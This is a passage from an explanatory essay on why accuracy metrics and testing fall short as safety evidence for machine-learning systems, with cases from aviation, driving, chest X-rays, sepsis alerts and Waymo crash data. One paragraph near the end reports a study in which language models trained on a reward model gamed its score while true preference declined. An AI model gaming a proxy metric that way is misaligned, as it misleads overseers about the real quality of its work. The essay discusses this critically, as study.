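Some of Pai's work has contributed to the joint aviation standard for machine learning. In their slides on the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Pai's derivation is the strongest case for this description. It starts from a hazard and uses a stated failure rate and a known confirmation rule to calculate the required recall, so anyone who disputes the result can point to the step they reject. Without such a derivation, the description sounds like the habit of quoting an accuracy figure and calling the model safe.

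For the claim to hold, the threshold has to come from an analysis of the actual use. The performance figure has to measure missed signs, the event that matters here, or the engineers need evidence for the formula that links performance on single images to missed signs. Every other dangerous failure, including false alerts, needs its own limit. The test conditions also have to match those in use.

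Matching the conditions is the hardest part on public roads. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) defines acceptable safety as a minimum probability that the system meets its guarantees over all the inputs it will encounter. But nobody fully knows how often each critical situation occurs in traffic, so Burton concludes that a measured failure rate can only approximate the real one. He suggests limiting the number of successive errors as well as the average error rate.

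Taxiing is a more favourable case. An airport has a limited number of No Entry signs, and engineers could photograph them all in different seasons and weather. A large test programme could also check a target of 2 in 10,000. The slogan still overstates what the draft does, because the draft also requires a hazard analysis and a controlled development process.

### Pedestrians at a crossing

In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) tried to derive similar requirements for pedestrian detection without a numerical safety target. They write the requirements as a contract. If the inputs satisfy certain assumptions, for example that street furniture may partly hide a pedestrian, the model must meet its guarantees with at least a given probability. The guarantees limit misses and false alarms per frame, but the paper leaves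 the limits as placeholders. It concentrates on what engineers must argue before a test score counts as evidence, for example that the test images could reveal the relevant faults and that the score relates to performance in use.

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) require a car travelling at 60 km/h to identify pedestrians at or near a crossing from 50 metres away, and to miss each of them in no more than one frame in five. They explain the 50 metres as the distance for a comfortable stop. But if the car loses 20 km/h every second, as they assume, it would stop in 25 metres. The other 25 metres allow about 1.5 seconds at full speed for detecting the pedestrian and deciding to brake.

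The stated reasons for the one-in-five limit are the frame rate of 30 images a second, the car's limited computing power, and the fact that the next component ignores changes lasting a single frame. Pai has a similar limit of 18.7% misses in each run of twelve images, which is the binomial mean plus one standard deviation for the permitted miss rate of 0.1. A network with independent misses at exactly that rate would exceed the limit in about 11% of runs. The pedestrian rule is easier to explain to a driver, but it wasn't derived from an accident rate, so nobody can say how many accidents it would allow.

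Gauerhof and colleagues could not test their rule because they had no software to check each pedestrian across successive frames. Instead, they measured misses in single images, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. The average miss rate was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, and 8% for fully visible pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels. The network did worst on small figures, which are often the distant pedestrians the car has to detect in time to stop. The data also contained few pedestrians as far away as 50 metres.

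*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) does start from a permitted failure rate, for a whole vehicle on a motorway. The model multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error would be dangerous, adds up the results over the speed ranges, and solves for the error rate. This accounts for exposure, which the pedestrian rule leaves out, but it assumes that misses are equally common at all speeds, although a faster car has to detect vehicles further away.

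*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) makes the one-in-five rule testable for an emergency braking system run in a simulator. In 99% of five-image sequences, the system must not miss any pedestrian in more than one frame (20%), and the paper sets separate limits for false negatives and false positives. This requirement is much stricter than the original rule. A detector that misses a pedestrian in each frame independently with probability 0.2 meets the original rule on average, but it would miss a given pedestrian at most once in only 74% of five-image sequences.

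A requirement on sequences would suit the sign detector too. Engineers could keep Pai's target of 2 missed signs in 10,000 and test it on complete approaches, reporting results separately for low sun, rain and worn signs.

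## What a confusion matrix leaves out

In a hypothetical test, two detectors each face 100 dangerous events. Ten are severe and do 100 units of harm each if a detector misses them. The other ninety are minor and do 1 unit each. Both detectors find 80 events and raise the same number of false alarms, so they have identical confusion matrices and score the same on every metric calculated from them.

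| | Severe events missed | Minor events missed | Recall | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector A** | 0 of 10 | 20 of 90 | 0.80 | 20 |
| **Detector B** | 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 0.80 | 1,010 |

Detector B does about 50 times as much harm as detector A. The total risk is a sum over all types of failure:

risk = Σ (frequency of failure type × severity of failure type).

A confusion matrix gives only the total number of misses, so an analyst cannot calculate the harm they cause from it alone. The calculation is possible in the example because someone has already sorted the events and assigned a harm value to each. Together, the 100 events could do 1,090 units of harm, of which detector A prevents 98% and detector B only 7%. On a road, however, the harm from missing the same object can change from one second to the next.

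### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

Standard detection metrics count a van as one object whether it is pulling out in front of a car or parked in a side street, where it hardly matters to the car. In 2020 Jonah Philion, Amlan Kar and Sanja Fidler proposed weighting a detector's errors by how much they change the car's plan. They trained a neural network to predict where a car would drive over the next few seconds, given the objects around it. They then ran the network twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected objects, and measured how much the two predictions differed.

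The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p × ln(p/q), where p is the probability of each possible movement given the true objects and q is its probability given the detected ones. To simplify, suppose that the car can only brake or carry on. With a pedestrian ahead, the planner gives braking a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses the pedestrian, this falls to 0.1, and the divergence is

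0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76.

If the detector instead misses a distant van and the probability of braking falls only to 0.88, the divergence is about 0.002. Each error counts as one false negative in a confusion matrix.

Philion, Kar and Fidler chose scenes on which their metric and the standard ones disagreed, and found that their metric matched human judgement 79% of the time. That is encouraging, but the comparison was with people's opinions about danger rather than with actual accidents. In 2023 Tim Schreier, Katrin Renz, Andreas Geiger and Kashyap Chitta put 16 detectors into a complete driving system in a simulator and compared each detector's scores with how well the car drove. The usual metric, average precision, summarises precision over a range of recalls. A score that also included errors in properties such as an object's position, size and speed predicted driving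 performance better than average precision did. Schreier and colleagues warned against relying exclusively on metrics that use a planner.

A plan-based metric therefore seems reasonable to use alongside the ordinary ones, though there is little evidence so far that it predicts danger better than they do. Its weights come from the planner, so if the planner responds too weakly to cyclists, missing one will barely change the plan and the error will look harmless. An average over thousands of scenes can also look good even if one of them would have ended in a collision.

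### Weak groups inside a good average

An untreated collapsed lung can kill a patient. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network for detecting collapsed lungs, using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether each collapsed lung in the test set had one.

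| Collapsed lungs in the test set | ROC area | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain (80%) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain (20%) | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The network's overall ROC area was 0.87, but this mostly reflected its performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. It did worst on untreated patients, for whom a miss is most dangerous, so it is a real but milder version of detector B.

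Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the problem hidden stratification. A class such as "collapsed lung" contains distinct groups of cases that nobody has labelled, and a model can do badly on one group without much effect on the average. This also happens when the images contain no obvious clue like a chest drain. A model for hip fractures had a recall of 0.981 on 643 fractures but only 0.900 on the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases and, on these figures, about a third of the misses.

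Reporting results separately for each recorded group can miss larger differences in performance. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used 223,228 chest X-rays with more than 80 recorded attributes and trained a model to detect enlarged hearts. Recall ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across groups based on recorded attributes, such as sex, age, race and the angle of the X-ray. When an algorithm sorted the test images into 15 groups of similar cases, recall ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across those groups.

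Part of this wider range is circular, because the algorithm sorted the images partly by the model's own predictions. A group of images with high scores will have high recall and many false alarms, and the group with a recall of 0.98 had a specificity of only 0.02. Only one of the 15 groups differed significantly from the rest in ROC area, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Still, in two groups whose only clear common feature was tubes or other devices, recall was 0.39 and 0.15, and nothing in the records explained the difference.

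Clustering can also fail to find a weak group. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering algorithms usually compare images by a network's internal features, and that networks learn to ignore variations irrelevant to their task. The features may therefore not reflect a small change in how a scanner produces images, even if that change causes errors.

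Even when analysts know which group to check, they may have too few cases to measure the model's performance precisely. Bissoto and colleagues report a recall of 0.39, plus or minus 0.25, for patients who also had a collapsed lung. *meval* (2025), which presents statistical tools for analyzing groups, notes that most guidance on evaluating models deals with the whole test set and offers little help with groups within it.

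### Wrong labels

Every cell in a confusion matrix depends on somebody having recorded the right answer. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) asked several people to check each possible pedestrian in the labelled images of KITTI, a collection of street scenes that driving researchers have used for years. They found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or in the wrong place. Automatic methods for finding such errors missed up to 66% of them.

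Missing labels can make a detector's recall look higher than it is. Suppose 18 of 100 pedestrians have no label because they are small or half hidden. A detector finds 78 of the 82 labelled pedestrians and 4 of the other 18. Its measured recall is 78/82, or 0.951, but its true recall is 82/100, or 0.820. The four unlabelled pedestrians it found count as false alarms, which lowers its measured precision.

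The frequency of such errors depends on which objects should be labelled. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of KITTI and three other collections, found 60% more objects in KITTI than its original labels cover. Many of these were in areas that the original labellers had deliberately marked as not worth labelling. Missing labels for larger, clearly identifiable objects came to 2.4% of the original number of labels in KITTI and 7.3% in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

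Detectors' scores changed with the new labels, but their ranking stayed largely the same. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports the same pattern for ten widely used test sets and estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of their labels are wrong. A stable ranking helps a researcher choose the better of two models, but an engineer with a safety target needs the miss rate itself. If one label in 30 is wrong, nobody can confirm a miss rate of one in 1,000 without first correcting the labels.

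### The Epic sepsis model

Experts sometimes cannot agree on the right label, as with sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the symptoms are vague and doctors often cannot tell when it began. In 2018 Epic, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The company reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

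Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The ROC area was only 0.63. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the published counts give this confusion matrix:

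| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis (2,552 stays)** | 843 | 1,709 |
| **No sepsis (35,903 stays)** | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases (a recall of 0.33) while raising alerts for 18% of all stays. Precision was 0.12, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

These figures are poor, but they still overstate the model's usefulness because the matrix counts all 843 true positives equally. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics promptly. Clinicians treated the other 660 in good time, so an alert was probably less useful for them.

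The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came largely from the labels. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had noticed, at about the time they noticed it. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria instead and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

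Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold could only have lowered the recall of 0.33, and it would not have changed the ROC area.

### Alerts that come too late

A later study at Michigan looked more closely at timing. The researchers calculated the ROC area from the scores that the model had given to 77,000 adults, then repeated the calculation using only the scores from before certain events. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results:

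| Scores included | ROC area |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The last figure is barely better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the model was relying on signs that doctors were already concerned, such as the tests and treatments they had ordered. It looked accurate overall because many of its correct answers were ones doctors already knew.

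*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same result from 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments in 2023. The model raised an alert in 7,183 of them. Its precision was 31.4% (2,253 correct alerts) if sepsis at any time during the visit counts, but only 7.6% (550 correct alerts) if the sepsis must begin within six hours after the alert. In half of the 2,253 cases, the alert came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

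(The same study gives recall within six hours as 14.7%. It reaches that figure by counting 1,703 patients who had sepsis outside the window as patients without sepsis. As a share of all 5,433 sepsis cases, the 550 timely alerts come to about 10%.)

The confusion matrix for the aircraft sign detector has the same weakness. It counts a detection 20 metres from the sign as a true positive, even though that is too late for an aircraft at full taxiing speed.

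### A better model that varies between hospitals

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and admissions at four US health systems. Its ROC area ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version at the same health systems. The new version's ROC area stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, so Epic seems to have fixed much of the timing problem. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

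Any accuracy figure for the model still depends on which definition of sepsis is chosen. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the new version's scores for 198,494 visits and admissions with three official definitions. For the same model and patients, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the area under the ROC curve from 0.85 to 0.94.

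The test in the four health systems also left out some patients. On Epic's advice, Wong, Currey and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if there was no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The model's recall on the remaining 70% was 0.60, so it gave a usable warning for only about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

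Results differed considerably between the four systems. To reach a recall of 0.60, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Precision at those thresholds ranged from 0.13 to 0.26. The model did better where more patients arrived with sepsis and worse in large specialist hospitals, where more patients developed it after admission. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern from an earlier study of the original version at nine hospitals. That version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

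These are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers tested a model on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies describe three ways it arises. Developers may have had too little data from part of the operating domain, they may have trained the model on simulated scenes that differ from real ones, or cases that were rare in training may become common in use. This last change raises the error rate because training reduces the total number of errors, which tends to make a model good at common cases at the expense of rare ones.

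Suppose that the sign detector finds 98% of signs in ordinary light and 60% in low sun, and that 5% of the test images show low sun. Its recall on the test set is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.961.

At a northern airport in winter, low sun might affect 40% of the images. Recall would then fall to

0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.828,

with no change to the detector. If the engineers have measured recall separately for low sun, they can predict this drop. If they have only the overall figure, they will find out in December.

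### What people do with the alerts

Whether an alert prevents harm also depends on the person who receives it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The hospitals had not tuned the model, and staff did not see its scores. The paper first used the usual method, with one score for each stay. This was the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else. The ROC area was 0.86, and there were about six false alerts for each true one.

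Nurses and doctors, however, receive alerts hour by hour rather than once per stay, and they don't know in advance which hours will matter. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the predictions hour by hour, the ROC area fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts for each true one rose to 24. They then simulated muting repeated alerts for a few hours, as many hospitals do. With eight hours of muting, the ROC area was 0.53. A likely reason is that early false alarms silenced later alerts, when patients really were developing sepsis.

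That last figure is probably too pessimistic for hospitals that tune the model. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for individual predictions with a tuned version, though without muting. In both studies, most alerts were false.

People's reactions can also change the labels. In the study of four health systems, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore turn itself into a true positive, while a patient with sepsis whom everybody overlooks never appears as a miss. (The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests that the first effect was small.)

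A model with poor metrics may still be useful. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after an alert based on Epic's model was introduced. They doubt the size of the effect because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and because staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate without preventing any deaths. But the study at least measured deaths, and a confusion matrix for the model could not have shown whether the alert prevented any.

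### Would better metrics close the gaps?

People who favour metrics can reply that all these problems call for better metrics. Developers could report recall for every group, weight misses by severity, count an alert only if it leaves time to act, and check the labels before they start. This is a strong reply, because metrics revealed almost every failure described above. The chest drain problem showed up when the ROC area was calculated separately for patients without drains, and the late alert problem showed up when it was calculated for early scores.

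But in each case, somebody first had to know what to measure. A radiologist noticed the drains by looking at the missed cases one at a time. The Michigan researchers checked the timing because they knew that doctors order blood cultures once they suspect sepsis. Better metrics can close the gaps people have identified, provided there is enough data for each group and the severity ratings are sound.

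They can't measure a hazard that is absent from the test set. Suppose that in the two-detector example there is also a catastrophic event, with a harm of 10,000, that makes up one in 1,000 dangerous events. Per 100 events, its average contribution to the possible harm is

0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000,

as much as all ten severe events together. But a test with 100 randomly chosen events has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophic ones (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Weighting by severity makes no difference if there is nothing to weight. Developers can add such events to the test on purpose, but only if they have thought of them.

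Some properties belong to the whole system rather than the model. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) sorted the qualities that standards and earlier studies list for AI systems into 80 groups and judged that 10 of them could be tested only on the complete system. They also asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or should test, and accuracy and similar measures were by far the most common answers.

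Live monitoring has similar limits. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reviewed 36 publicly documented incidents and classed 53% as silent, meaning that the measurements in place looked normal while the system was failing. The exact share deserves little weight because the sample is small and the paper wrongly treats the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software as an AI system. In a more specific example that Bajaj cites, a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

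The remaining problem is that a team that has to reach a target on a metric will look for the easiest way to do it, which may do little for safety. This gets worse as the metric becomes more important. The developers of detector B could raise its recall from 0.80 to 0.90 by getting it to detect the ten severe events it misses, which would reduce the harm from 1,010 to 10. Getting it to detect the ten minor events it misses would raise recall by the same amount but only reduce the harm to 1,000. If minor events are easier to detect, most teams with a deadline will start with those.

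Automatic training can exploit a metric much more thoroughly than people do. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied language models being trained to score highly on a reward model, a network that estimates how much people would like an answer. They used a second, larger reward model to represent people's real preferences. As training continued, the smaller model's scores kept rising while the larger model's rose and then fell, so the smaller model's scores alone would not have revealed the decline.

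Severity weights make the easy route for detector B much less attractive, because the ten minor events would now count for almost nothing. They also give the team a reason to argue about how events are weighted. If the team persuades the analysts to reclassify one of the severe events that detector B misses as minor, the recorded harm falls by 99 units even though the detector hasn't changed.

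## How much testing a safety claim needs

A team can count the right failures honestly and still run too few tests. A system that fails once in every 50 uses has a 13% chance of getting through 100 tests without a failure. The rarer failures have to be, the more tests the team needs, and the strictest targets require far more than anyone can run.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the failure probability is below p, engineers run enough trials that a system failing at that rate would probably have failed at least once. At the usual confidence level of 95%, this means

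(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 trials, or about 30,000.

Here, "95% confidence" means that a system whose true failure probability was p or higher would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the system meets its target, because that probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

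Engineers can allow for failures if they run more trials. Allowing one failure, the same claim needs about 47,000 trials, and allowing two, it needs about 63,000. They have to decide how many failures to allow before testing starts. If a team plans 30,000 trials with no failures, sees one and extends the test to 47,000, the chance of passing a system exactly at the limit rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

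The robot guard described earlier, which may fail on at most one demand in 500, needs 1,497 trials without a failure. Workers step within the arm's reach only once a year, so the engineers would have to stage these trials, with people of different heights in different clothes. The guard also has to be much better than its target to be likely to pass. Even a guard that fails once in 5,000 demands, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the test.

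### Confidence intervals

When failures are common enough to count, engineers can estimate their rate and report a confidence interval, a range that shows how much chance could have affected the estimate. A method for calculating 95% intervals should produce ranges that contain the true value about 95% of the time. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, a model has an accuracy of 0.950. If it gave 38 correct answers out of 40, the interval runs from 0.835 to 0.986. With 3,800 out of 4,000, it runs from 0.943 to 0.956.

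Only the positive cases affect the estimate of recall. The hypothetical sign detector found 80 of 100 signs, which gives an interval of about 0.71 to 0.87 for its recall. Adding 10,000 images without a sign would make the test set much larger but leave that interval unchanged.

### The hours behind each SIL

For a function that acts continuously, engineers apply the bound to hours instead of trials, dividing 3 by the permitted hourly failure rate to get the number of test hours needed. Each SIL covers a tenfold band of failure rates, so that number depends on which end of the band they want to demonstrate.

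| Level | Failure-free hours for the upper limit of the band | Failure-free hours for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ |

Braband and Schäbe give 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. These figures come from opposite ends of the bands. If the upper limit is enough, as their SIL 4 figure implies, SIL 1 needs only 3 × 10⁵ hours, a tenth of what they state. (An annex to IEC 61508 uses the lower limit, which makes SIL 4 ten times harder instead.)

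The correction makes SIL 1 look achievable, since 35 machines running day and night would accumulate 300,000 hours in a year. For SIL 4, even the lower figure would take one machine about 34,000 years, or a thousand machines 34 years. Braband and Schäbe conclude that assessors will have to analyse the model itself, because so many failure-free hours are hard to collect.

### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

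Showing that a system meets the aviation target for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered direct testing and two apparent shortcuts, and argued that no statistical method avoids this problem.

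One approach is to extrapolate with reliability growth models, which use the times between past failures to predict the next one, assuming that software generally improves as developers fix its faults. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied several such models to 51 months of test driving by Waymo, the driverless car developer, during which human drivers took over from the software 528 times. After some correction, most of the models gave a median distance to the next takeover of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

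A forecast like that helps a company plan its tests, but it can't support a claim about very rare accidents. The latest software change might have made the car much worse, and the forecast would not reflect this until the next failure.

The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose two teams write separate programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the system fails at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But different programmers can make the same mistakes, especially on the hardest parts of a problem. To confirm that the programs almost never fail together, engineers would have to test the pair for about as long as they would have tested a single program against the original target.

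Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion in a paper that they also published in 1993. Looking back on it, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that targets such as 10⁻⁹ per hour prompted the work. One of their calculations starts from an assessor with no useful prior knowledge, who has watched a system run for T hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

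T / (T + t).

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the system has only an even chance of running another 10,000 without one. Its chance of failing in the next hour is about 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the aviation target. They also found that adding other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helped but did not close the gap.

These arguments concern what engineers can demonstrate before a system enters service. A program could still be reliable enough, and a long service record may eventually suggest that it was.

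### How far a car would have to drive

Fatal car crashes are less rare than catastrophic aircraft failures, but still too rare for ordinary test driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, started from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, a company would need

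ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years.

This is the easiest version of the problem, because it assumes a perfect record. Suppose instead that the cars do sometimes kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers, or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. For an 80% chance of demonstrating that improvement at 95% confidence, the company needs

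0.872 × 10⁻⁸ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 0.872 × 10⁻⁸)]² ≈ 11 billion miles.

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 95% confidence and 80% power. The same fleet would need about 500 years. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so demonstrating a 20% improvement in the injury rate would take only 161 million miles.

### Starting from prior evidence

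The main reply to this is that engineers usually have some evidence before testing begins, such as simulation results, a verified emergency-stop system, or experience with similar products. Bayesian methods express this evidence as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and then update it with the test results.

The difficulty is choosing the prior. When a test produces few failures or none, an arbitrary choice can determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor commits only to a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". The method then finds the least favourable prior that is consistent with this belief. If θ is the confidence in the goal, ε is the goal and p is the failure rate to be claimed, then after n miles without a death the assessor can have a confidence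 of at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In their example, a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers but needs to show only that they are as safe. The table gives the death-free miles required for 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues report the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Confidence in the design goal before road testing | Miles without a death |
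|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

A company with strong prior evidence can thus drive 200 million fewer test miles than Kalra and Paddock's figure, but its safety claim then depends mostly on the prior rather than the road test. As the last row shows, anyone who is already 95% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs no test driving at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to justify priors strong enough for the reliability that people want from driverless cars.

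A single death also raises the required mileage much more under this method than under the classical one. By its formula, the requirement in the 90% row rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical requirement rises only from 275 million to 435 million. Under the least favourable prior, a car that meets its goal might almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

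In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that even a conservative calculation can be too optimistic if the records lack detail. They consider a monitor that can override a car's planned movement. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous movement. If it fails once after a long period without failures, an assessor who doesn't know which kind of failure occurred may calculate that a moderate amount of further testing will restore confidence. If the assessor does know, and has set a minimum plausible rate for each kind, the further testing needed can be about 1,000 times as much. Without those minimum rates, no amount of testing is enough, because a good monitor might never make that particular mistake.

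The basic calculation also assumes that trials are independent. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who has some doubt about this assumption. As the failure-free record grew, the confidence the assessor could justify rose at first and then fell towards zero. A very long clean record may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

Even so, the Bayesian approach is better than ignoring the other evidence, and it requires the assessor to state how strong that evidence is. It is most convincing for moderate targets. Zhao and colleagues need fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 miles, if they start with 90% confidence that the system meets a goal of one in 10,000. The classical method needs about 3,000 miles.

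### What Waymo's miles support

Waymo has now driven about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock asked for. According to Waymo's published safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers over the same distance.

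The cars were in about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If we treat the human rate as known, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. For serious crashes, the counts are only about 3 and 58, so the interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%. Neither reduction is plausibly due to chance.

A biased comparison would be a more likely explanation. Waymo calculates the human rate from police records for the same areas and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. But the human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the result doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

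The data therefore strongly support the claim that these cars, on these streets, have been in far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver. Support for a claim about deaths alone is much weaker. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test fatal crashes separately. Even with no deaths, the distance would be just short of the 275 million miles needed. That threshold is also a poor fit because it comes from all US roads, including motorways, while Waymo's data cover city streets.

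The fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, but the ratio of deaths to injuries could differ between software and human drivers. A car that almost never crashes might still hit something at full speed if it fails to see it. Waymo also cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these simulations, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had caused them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how realistic the simulations are.

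The figures also combine every software release that Waymo has used without a driver. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that data from earlier versions probably can't support a reliability claim about a learned component, because engineers can't explain the models well enough. Zhao and colleagues are slightly more optimistic, arguing that if an unchanged safety subsystem prevents most accidents, the overall accident rate may stay roughly constant while the learned parts change.

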